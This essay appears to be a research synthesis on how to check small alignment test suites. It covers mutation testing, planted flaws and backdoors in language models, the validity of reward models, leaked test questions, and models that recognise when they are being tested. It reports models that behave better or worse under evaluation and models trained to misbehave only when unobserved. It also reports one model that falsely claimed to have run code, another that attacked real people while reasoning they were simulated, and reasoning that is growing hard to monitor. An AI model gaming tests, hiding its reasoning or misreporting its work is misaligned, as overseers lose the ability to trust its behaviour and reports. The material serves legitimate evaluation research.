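Software engineers deal with this by looking for redundant mutants. In the table, C gets wrong every question that D gets wrong, so any suite that kills D also kills C, and C adds nothing to the test of the suite. E makes the mutant without accuracy redundant in the same way. That leaves B, D and E, which *Cerebro* (2021) would call *subsuming mutants*. Counting only these three puts Q5 ahead of Q3, because Q5 kills two of them and Q3 kills one. The two questions tie when all mutants are counted, since each kills three of the five that any question can kill.

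In ordinary software, most mutants can be redundant. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites studies in which only 9–10% of the mutants of Java programs, and 1% of those of C programs, contributed anything. According to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017), a large study found that redundant mutants can reverse the conclusion of an experiment that compares testing methods.

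Two training runs of the same reinforcement-learning program give different agents, so a single difference in behaviour proves little. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used the same ten random seeds to train ten ordinary agents and ten mutants, whose training was altered to include a fault that developers had reported online, such as a badly chosen discount γ. They compared the failures in each pair using Fisher's exact test. With 50 episodes per agent, one failure by the ordinary agent against nine by the mutant counts as a kill (p = 0.02), but two against eight does not (p = 0.09). The suite kills the mutant overall if it kills at least half of the pairs, leaving out any in which the ordinary agent did worse.

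Thomas and colleagues dropped mutants that even the training situations could not distinguish from the original, and mutants that failed in over 90% of the situations the original could handle. They then compared a weak test set of situations that were easy for the original with a strong set of situations where a neural network predicted failure. On LunarLander, a landing game, with agents trained by PPO, a common algorithm, the weak set killed 8% of the mutants and the strong set killed 73%. Both sets killed about 83% of the mutants from an older tool, introduced in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), so those mutants were too easy to kill to show which set was better.

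The gap between 8% and 73% probably overstates how much better the strong set would be on new faults, because the network that chose its situations was trained on the same mutants. Comparing success rates would also miss a mutant that succeeds as often as the original while pursuing a different goal, so a value tester should compare the agents' choices as well.

The most worrying result for value suites is about missing prohibitions. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten systems in which several language-model agents pass tasks to one another. One system has an agent that answers general questions and must not change seat bookings. Removing that prohibition doesn't affect most customers' requests.

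The best of three ordinary suites killed 71.7% of mutants when any change in the tools and agents used counted as a kill, but only 55.9% when only forbidden tool calls counted. The ordinary suites killed just 19–28% of the mutants that removed a restriction. A suite with a task for every agent, tool, restriction and handover killed all the mutants, as expected, since the mutants alter those same elements. For the office assistant, a suite of ordinary invoices could easily miss D, so the tester needs at least one question per prohibition that gives the assistant a reason to break it.

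### Flaws planted in language models

Researchers can also train a flaw into a language model and see whether an auditor can find it without being told what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 flaws in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each flaw using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its flaw, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

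| Condition | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| With summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| With the best tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Easiest training method, averaged over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest training method, averaged over tools | 22.2% |

Detection rates differed widely between flaws, which the averages don't show. With Petri, the auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. For a flaw involving animal welfare, using Petri reduced the auditor's successes from 60 to 37. Petri was using its default scenarios, which mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, so this is weak evidence against the tool. Testers should report a separate detection rate for each flaw, since the average can be good even when one flaw is almost never detected.

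People have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which conversation alone was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

AuditBench measures how often an auditor finds a real flaw, but a value tester also needs to know how often the auditor would flag a sound model. AuditBench can't measure this because all 56 of its models have a flaw. False alarms are a real risk. When one tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, they often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

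Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used matched controls in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, and five controls that never misbehaved. Ten prompting methods, each using 100 answers per model, failed to distinguish the two groups.

Briefly training the models on blatant examples of the flaw did separate them. Only a small share of the adjustable parameters was free to change, and models that already had the flaw learned it faster. The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them, compared with 0% for two behaviours the model isn't known to have.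 However, the tester must already suspect a flaw to collect examples of it, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

They also screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven showed their planted flaw clearly enough to use. Without this check, a suite may appear to miss flaws that the models barely show.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the internal activity of 33 specially trained models reveals what the training was about. But training can also damage a model in ways that hide the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that in one public collection, a score for chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and one for how natural the reasoning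 looked had fallen to 46.7%. In another collection, a tool that reads likely words from a model's internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

With a suite of questions, damage could also cause a false success, if a model fails because it has become clumsy rather than because of its values. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the flaw with and without its trigger, and checking that the model is otherwise as capable and natural as the original. To reduce damage, they blend the two models' weights:

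(1 − q) × original + q × flawed, with q between 0 and 1

Lowering q repairs more of the damage but also weakens the flaw. The tester can add a control system that has had the same amount of training on harmless material. If the control also fails the suite, the suite is detecting the effects of training rather than the flaw.

### Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts behaviour

A reward model's accuracy on test answers matters only if it leads to good behaviour in the language models that depend on the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does for two uses of reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%.

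The first use is *best-of-n selection*, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With n = 16, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on seven tasks. The second use is reinforcement learning, where the link was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained, or had learned from different prompts.

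Other studies also find that benchmark scores are only weakly linked to results after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score. For instance, a small reward model tended to let the language model raise its reward by writing longer answers.

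*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasons and scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. Training with the first steadily improved a language model. Training with the second raised the reward just as steadily, but the quality of the answers collapsed. The second model was more often right for a bad reason, since its reasons failed to match the reference in 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for the first. For example, a reward model might prefer a comforting answer because it has bullet points, and reinforcement learning can then produce answers that have bullet points but aren't comforting.

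A benchmark that matches the intended use can also help. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared a general multilingual benchmark with one about culture. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its tests of individual users' preferences predict best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

| Measure | Use | Link with results |
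|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | correlation of 0.87 |
| Accuracy, in Lai and colleagues' study | Reinforcement learning | correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Accuracy with sound reasons, on one benchmark in that study | Reinforcement learning | correlation of 0.947 |
| General multilingual benchmark | Reinforcement learning | r² below 0.1 |
| Matched cultural benchmark | Reinforcement learning | r² above 0.6 |

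The 0.947 needs some caution because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rate of bad reasons of any model on RewardBench 2, at 1.7%, so the measure may favour models whose reasons resemble Gemini's.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model only has to rank the kind of answers the language model already writes. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write whatever scores highest, which can include answers unlike any in the benchmark.

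Some ranking mistakes are also harmless or even useful in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how an answer's probability changes under a standard method. In the simplest case, training pushes an answer up or down at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model can give three answers, and the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre one a reward of 0:

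| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0 | −0.160 | −0.025 |
| Mediocre | 45% | 0.6 | +0.126 | −0.023 |
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.034 | +0.048 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer gains almost four times as fast as the best one, and training can stall on the mediocre answer. With the mistaken rewards, only the best answer gains. The reward model would still score lower on an accuracy test because it fails to rank the mediocre answer above the poor one. Mistakes about answers that the model being trained almost never writes neither help nor harm training much. Shang and colleagues built versions of the accuracy score that allow for this. These versions usually predicted training results better, though the correlation could still be weak.

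To validate a suite for reward models, a tester should therefore take the test answers from the language model that will be trained and include at least one short training run. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model family instead of using the top scorer itself.

### Errors in the answer key

A wrong entry in the answer key does little harm in a benchmark of 1,000 questions, but it can ruin a small suite. If each of ten entries has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is. If a system must match all ten entries to pass, a single wrong entry will make a perfectly aligned system fail.

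Automatic graders make mistakes even when they run code. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites a finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept incorrect repairs. The tester can check a grader by giving it answers already known to be correct or incorrect. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, takes correct sequences of actions and alters them in ways certain to keep them correct or make them incorrect. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates answers designed to fool the grader and reports both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Such a check should also include strange answers, because one agent learned during training to fill its outputs with complicated code, which overwhelmed the model used as a judge in an early version of Gaia2.

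Language models trained on similar text may share their mistakes, so when the key depends on judgement, a majority vote among several such judges has the same weakness as repeated runs of one model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a paper by Kohli titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so nine judges are equivalent to about two if ρ is 0.44. Adding people, or models from other developers, should help more than adding a tenth similar judge.

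Malik and colleagues kept a label for factual accuracy only if two model judges agreed on it, and they checked every maths and safety example by hand. For questions with several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", they required only that the reward model score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. A value suite can likewise accept more than one action.

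A tester can keep a contested question but give it less weight. Suppose an aligned system gives the right answer 95% of the time and a misaligned one 10% of the time. The misaligned system is then 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely to give a wrong answer. If there is a 20% chance that the answer key has the two answers reversed, the aligned system disagrees with the key 23% of the time and the misaligned one 74% of the time. The misaligned system is now only 3.2 times as likely to disagree with the key, so a disagreement should count for much less.

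The tester should decide which questions to drop or reweight before seeing how the system under test answers them. Otherwise the tester can too easily find fault with the questions that a favoured system failed. Dropping every contested question can also make the suite less informative, because people tend to disagree about hard conflicts of values, and those may be where a misaligned system behaves differently. Ling and colleagues describe methods that send people the answers that a model judge is most likely to have misjudged, so that reviewers spend their limited time where it can change the result.

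### What to report

Whoever uses the verdict needs to know what the suite could have detected. For the office assistant, a report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | A, against rankings with one concern moved to the top or deleted, except the deletion of speed |
| Assumptions | One ranking explains every choice, and slips are independent and affect 5% of answers |
| Validation systems | 50 misaligned and 20 aligned, none used in the design, with the evidence for each label |
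| False passes | 0 of 50, so at most 5.8%, with separate figures for each kind of fault |
| False fails | 1 of 20, so at most 21.6% |
| Answer key | Who judged the questions, how often they disagreed, and which questions the tester dropped |
| Verdict after a pass | The assistant probably has none of the listed faults in office tasks like those tested |

The probability that an assistant that passes the suite is aligned depends on both the suite's error rates and how common aligned assistants are among those tested. Suppose the suite passes 5% of misaligned assistants and fails 5% of aligned ones. If half of the assistants tested are aligned, 95% of those that pass are aligned. If only one in ten is aligned, the figure falls to 68%. The report should therefore state the two error rates separately, so that readers can combine them with their own prior estimate of how likely the assistant is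 to be aligned.

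## Keeping a small suite from being learned or recognised

Error rates measured on validation systems apply to later systems only if those systems have had no special preparation for the suite. That condition can fail in four ways, and each calls for different evidence:

| Problem | Example from the office | Evidence that would still help |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The training data contain Q5 and its answer | A new question about the same conflict |
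| Training on similar questions | The developer adds 500 examples of removing addresses from files | A privacy question of another kind, such as one about a phone call |
| Selection | The developer tests 50 versions and releases the best scorer | A test that played no part in choosing the version |
| Recognition | The assistant removes the addresses only when it takes the request for a test | Its behaviour in real use |

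Training on similar questions can be right. If D leaks addresses, its developer should teach it about privacy, and the lesson may extend to every kind of personal data. But passing Q4 and Q5 wouldn't show that the lesson had extended that far, because an assistant that learned only to remove addresses from files would pass both.

### Picking the version that scores best

Selection can mislead a developer who has never seen the questions. Suppose there are 50 versions of an assistant, and each answers 80% of questions correctly and independently. Any one version has a 1.2% chance of getting all 20 questions right. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

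1 − (1 − 0.8²⁰)⁵⁰ = 44%

The highest-scoring version scores 97% on average, although it is no better than the others. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of each score falls from 8.9 percentage points to 0.9, and the highest-scoring version scores about 82%.

Using a verification suite to select among versions multiplies false passes. In the table, a misaligned version is assumed to have a 10% chance of answering each question correctly by accident, and a version must get every question right to pass.

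| Questions | One misaligned version passes | At least one of 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.05% |

Two extra questions therefore more than make up for trying 50 versions. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, but it depends heavily on how good the questions are. If misaligned versions got each question right 80% of the time, the tester would need about 18 extra questions.

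Real versions are rarely independent. Fifty snapshots from one training run will make many of the same mistakes, so they offer fewer than 50 independent chances of a lucky pass. If they all behaved identically, the 44% chance of at least one lucky pass would fall back to 1.2%.

The risk is greater when the developer uses each score to decide what to change next. The answer key to 20 yes/no questions contains only 20 bits, so someone who saw the exact score after every submission could work out the key in 21 submissions by changing one answer at a time. Few developers would do that on purpose, but keeping every change that raises the score has a similar, slower effect. A tester who reports only "pass" or "fail" reveals much less about the key.

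A targeted suite is also easy to fit because it covers so few situations. A few training examples similar to each of Q1 to Q6 might correct all six answers without changing the assistant's other behaviour. Raising a score on 2,000 varied tasks would probably take a broader change.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 let developers consult the same test many times. Both limit how much each result reveals.

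Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* uses a practice set, which developers can study, and a hidden set. For each new version, the tester does the following:

1. Score the version on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, report only the practice score. The tester adds a little random noise to the threshold each time.
3. Otherwise, report the hidden score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, retire the hidden set.

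With high probability, every reported score is then close to that version's true score, even if earlier reports guided the later versions. The hidden set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of versions, and roughly with the square root of the budget. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the reusable holdout on 10,000 examples with random labels, where no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. When they used an ordinary hidden set to choose the classifier's inputs, its measured accuracy on that set was about 63%. With the reusable holdout, it stayed near 50%.

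Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the *Ladder* for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if the score beats the previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Competitors can't build on small lucky gains because they never see them. Its accuracy guarantee covers only the best score so far. Ignoring logarithms, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes eight times as many questions.

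Neither method works for a minimal suite. The reusable holdout must add enough noise to hide the effect of any single question on the score. One question moves the score by 0.01 percentage points in a suite of 10,000, but by five points in a suite of 20, and enough noise to hide a five-point change would also obscure the result.

Blum and Hardt's bound for the Ladder requires over 30,000 questions to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the best reported score among 50 versions is within ten points of the truth. If no version depends on earlier scores, a standard bound still requires 380. These are worst-case figures, and fewer questions would often be enough, but 20 is far too few. The Ladder also doesn't correct for a large lucky gain. If the best score so far is 80% and the next version happens to get all 20 questions right, the Ladder reports 100%.

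### How much overfitting researchers have found

Some of the clearest recent evidence that safety questions leak into training data comes from classifiers that flag harmful text. *Baszta* (2026) describes one for Polish. Its developers searched the training data for the exact text of six public safety benchmarks, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and had to discard two. This kind of search misses paraphrases and translations, so the real overlap may be larger.

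Classifiers can also do much worse on new prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one classifier, protectai-v2, scored perfectly on a benchmark that overlaps with public data but caught no harmful prompts in an unseen set. Young (2025) compared ten classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found that accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public ones. Both papers suggest that the classifiers had seen the public prompts in training. But Young's new prompts present harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may simply be harder.

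A more direct check is to hide part of a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in, which is much easier if the model has already seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this kind of check to compare newly generated questions about machine learning and finance with three existing benchmarks. Three frontier models guessed the hidden part correctly far less often on the new questions. This suggests that the older questions had leaked, although they test knowledge rather than values.

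Rewriting safety prompts can have little effect on average scores. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) used language models to rewrite the prompts of a 2024 benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmful requests. Across 14 models, scores on the new English prompts were 0.06 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten models' scores changed by less than 0.1, but a few changed a lot. The paper's ranking excludes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model.

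| Model | Score on 2024 prompts | Score on new prompts | Change in rank among 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1st to 1st |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 2nd to 7th |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 3rd to 2nd |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 6th to 10th |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 9th to 5th |

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 may have learned the old prompts or ones like them. They may also be more sensitive to the new style, which is more realistic and sometimes adds an appeal to authority. Scores alone can't separate these explanations.

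Older studies of image recognition also found less overfitting than many researchers had feared. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks that the field had reused for years. Accuracy on the new ImageNet test set was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the better models tended to lose less. If years of selection had inflated the scores, the top models should have lost more. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined over 100 machine-learning competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

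These results are reassuring for large benchmarks, but much less so for a suite of 20 questions. ImageNet's original test set contains 50,000 images, so chance has little effect on a model's score. None of the studies in this section measures how quickly developers overfit to a short test of conflicts between values.

### What each defence costs

**Private questions** stay out of public training data, and testers can still give every system the same ones. However, testing a model on its developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer won't store or train on them. Outsiders also can't check the answer key or repeat the test, and two organisations with different private suites can't compare their scores.

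**Fresh questions from a fixed generator**, such as GETA's, make leaks of old questions harmless, but they are a weak defence against a developer who trains on questions from the same generator or a similar one.

Fresh questions also make comparisons less precise. Suppose two systems each score around 80% on 20 questions. If they answer different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 12.6 percentage points. If they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, it is 8.9 points. A comparison using different questions would therefore need twice as many questions per system for the same precision. One edition may also be harder than another. Naphade and colleagues dealt with this by running every model on both the old and the new prompts, but that becomes impossible once a developer withdraws an old model.

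**Rotation** means preparing several suites and retiring each one after a fixed period. A tester with five suites of 20 questions can publish each one after retiring it, so that outsiders can inspect it. A pass on one suite means the same as a pass on another only if both have similar error rates. If the tester validates each suite on 50 misaligned and 20 aligned systems, five suites take 350 runs, compared with 70 for one. Repeating a few questions from one suite to the next makes scores easier to compare but exposes those questions for longer.

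A tester can detect a leak by writing a **paraphrased twin** for each question that might have leaked, with the same conflict but different details. Suppose a system that has seen the originals gets them all right but gets only 80% of the twins right. A sign test at the 5% level needs at least five pairs in which the system gets only the original right. It detects the leak 37% of the time with 20 pairs and 98% of the time with 50. A minimal suite therefore has too few questions for this test to reliably detect anything but a severe leak.

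The twins must also be equally difficult. *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026) shows how hard this is. It rewrote cases from an agent-safety benchmark in three ways and tested six models. Hiding the risk was the most consistently difficult change, while adding cues such as urgency or authority made some models too cautious and misled others. Because the rewrites were meant to expose new weaknesses, and did, a lower score on them is not evidence of a leak. To match the difficulty of twins, a tester can run both on models trained before either existed.

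**A reserve suite used once** is the best defence against selection. The tester keeps it hidden until the developer has chosen a version, then runs it on that version alone. In the example with 50 versions, the winner's chance of getting all 20 reserve questions right is 1.2%. If it fails and the developer tries nine more versions on the same reserve, the chance that at least one of the ten passes rises to 11%, so each new attempt needs a new reserve or a stricter pass mark. Small suites have an advantage here because replacing a 20-question suite takes only 20 more questions. But a single use can't rank the rejected versions or show whether this year's model is better than last year's.

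### Systems that recognise a test

A system can recognise a test even if every question is new and private. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

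Recognising a test affects the verdict only if it changes what the system does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Recognition can therefore cause false fails as well as false passes.

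In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a scenario that tempts models to cheat and added one line describing the environment as a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a result from one model may not hold for its successor. A tester can repeat this check with any suite by running it with and without such a notice. A difference shows that the system's behaviour depends on the notice, but finding no difference is less informative, because the system may have recognised the test both times.

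Bad behaviour counts against a system even if the system thinks it is being tested. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

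### What a pass identifies

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what testers can conclude from good behaviour. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
- The system's behaviour can depend on signs that are correlated with testing.
- Two possible systems behave identically in all the tested situations but differently in some others.

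No test restricted to those situations can tell the two systems apart. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's questions and the system's answers. These are the same for both systems, so both are equally likely to produce any given record, and no scoring rule can do better than guessing. A pass therefore shows only that the system belongs to a class whose members the test can't distinguish, which Santos-Grueiro calls an *indistinguishability set*.

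For example, suppose the office assistant has a 90% chance of being A, a 5% chance of being B, and a 5% chance of being a mixture that acts like A when it detects a test and like B otherwise. If the assistant makes no slips, a right answer to Q5 rules out B, leaving A at 94.7% and the mixture at 5.3%. A thousand more right answers in the same recognisable setting would not change those figures.

The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. Systems that ignore signs of testing can also be indistinguishable, as A and E were on the first five questions. Adding Q6 separates A from E, but no question separates A from the mixture if both can tell that the question is part of a test.

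Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to avoid lava. Visible guardrails surround the crossing in all 1,000 test layouts, but in use they are present only half the time. One agent is careful everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are no guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

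One objection is that training favours simple behaviour, so a system is unlikely to learn one policy for tests and another for real use. Santos-Grueiro responds with an experiment in which about 1,500 examples taught Llama 3.2 3B to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they didn't. The model then gave the right label for every unseen prompt. This shows that a model can easily learn to behave differently under evaluation when trained to, but not that ordinary training produces this behaviour.

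The dependence also broke down when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The model then gave no valid label two-thirds of the time, and 959 of its 960 valid labels were the one for evaluations. Santos-Grueiro concludes that behaviour under standard test instructions poorly predicts behaviour even in closely related settings. The result suggests that varying the instructions could expose a dependence this shallow.

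Santos-Grueiro stresses that the theorem does not imply that tests are useless or that well-behaved systems are deceptive. Failing a test still counts against a system. To learn more from a pass, the tester has to weaken one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Realistic tests, deployment data and internal evidence

Realistic tests contain fewer signs that a system could respond to. Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how much behaviour can change, where I is the information that the signs carry about whether the setting is a test:

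difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I)

A related limit is easier to apply. Suppose test and real situations are equally common, and the best possible judge, given all the information the system receives, can tell them apart with accuracy q. The frequency of any behaviour can then differ between testing and use by at most 2q − 1. If q is 52.5%, a system that never fails in the test can fail at most 5% of the time in use. If q is 60%, the limit rises to 20%. A tester can train a classifier to estimate q, but the system may detect signs that the classifier misses.

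Targeted suites are easy to recognise because they contain so many unusual situations. Suppose Q5's kind of conflict appears in 1% of the office's real tasks but in every test question. Given equal numbers of each, a judge who looks only for that conflict would tell test questions from real tasks correctly 99.5% of the time. The fair comparison is between test questions like Q5 and real tasks with the same kind of conflict. The tester should also place each question among ordinary tasks. This requires more answers from the system, but people don't have to judge the extra ones.

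Evidence from deployment avoids the problem of imitation. Developers can compare a system's decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two. Williams and colleagues' method of replaying real conversations is a compromise that works before release, though the replay may contain signs of a test.

Deployment data on rare conflicts is slow to collect. It takes 59 cases with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If the office handles 50 tasks a day and 1% resemble Q5, collecting those cases takes about four months, and the assistant could have leaked customers' addresses by then.

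Santos-Grueiro favours internal evidence. If two systems give the same answers but compute them differently, records of their internal activity might separate them. This requires a reliable way to tell which internal patterns indicate good values, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools provide one.

Developers already use such tools to look for test recognition. Anthropic read its models' internal activity during audits and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a tester can't tell how much less to trust a pass.

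A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but it may leave things out. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. If a model can do that much unwritten reasoning, a transcript that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.
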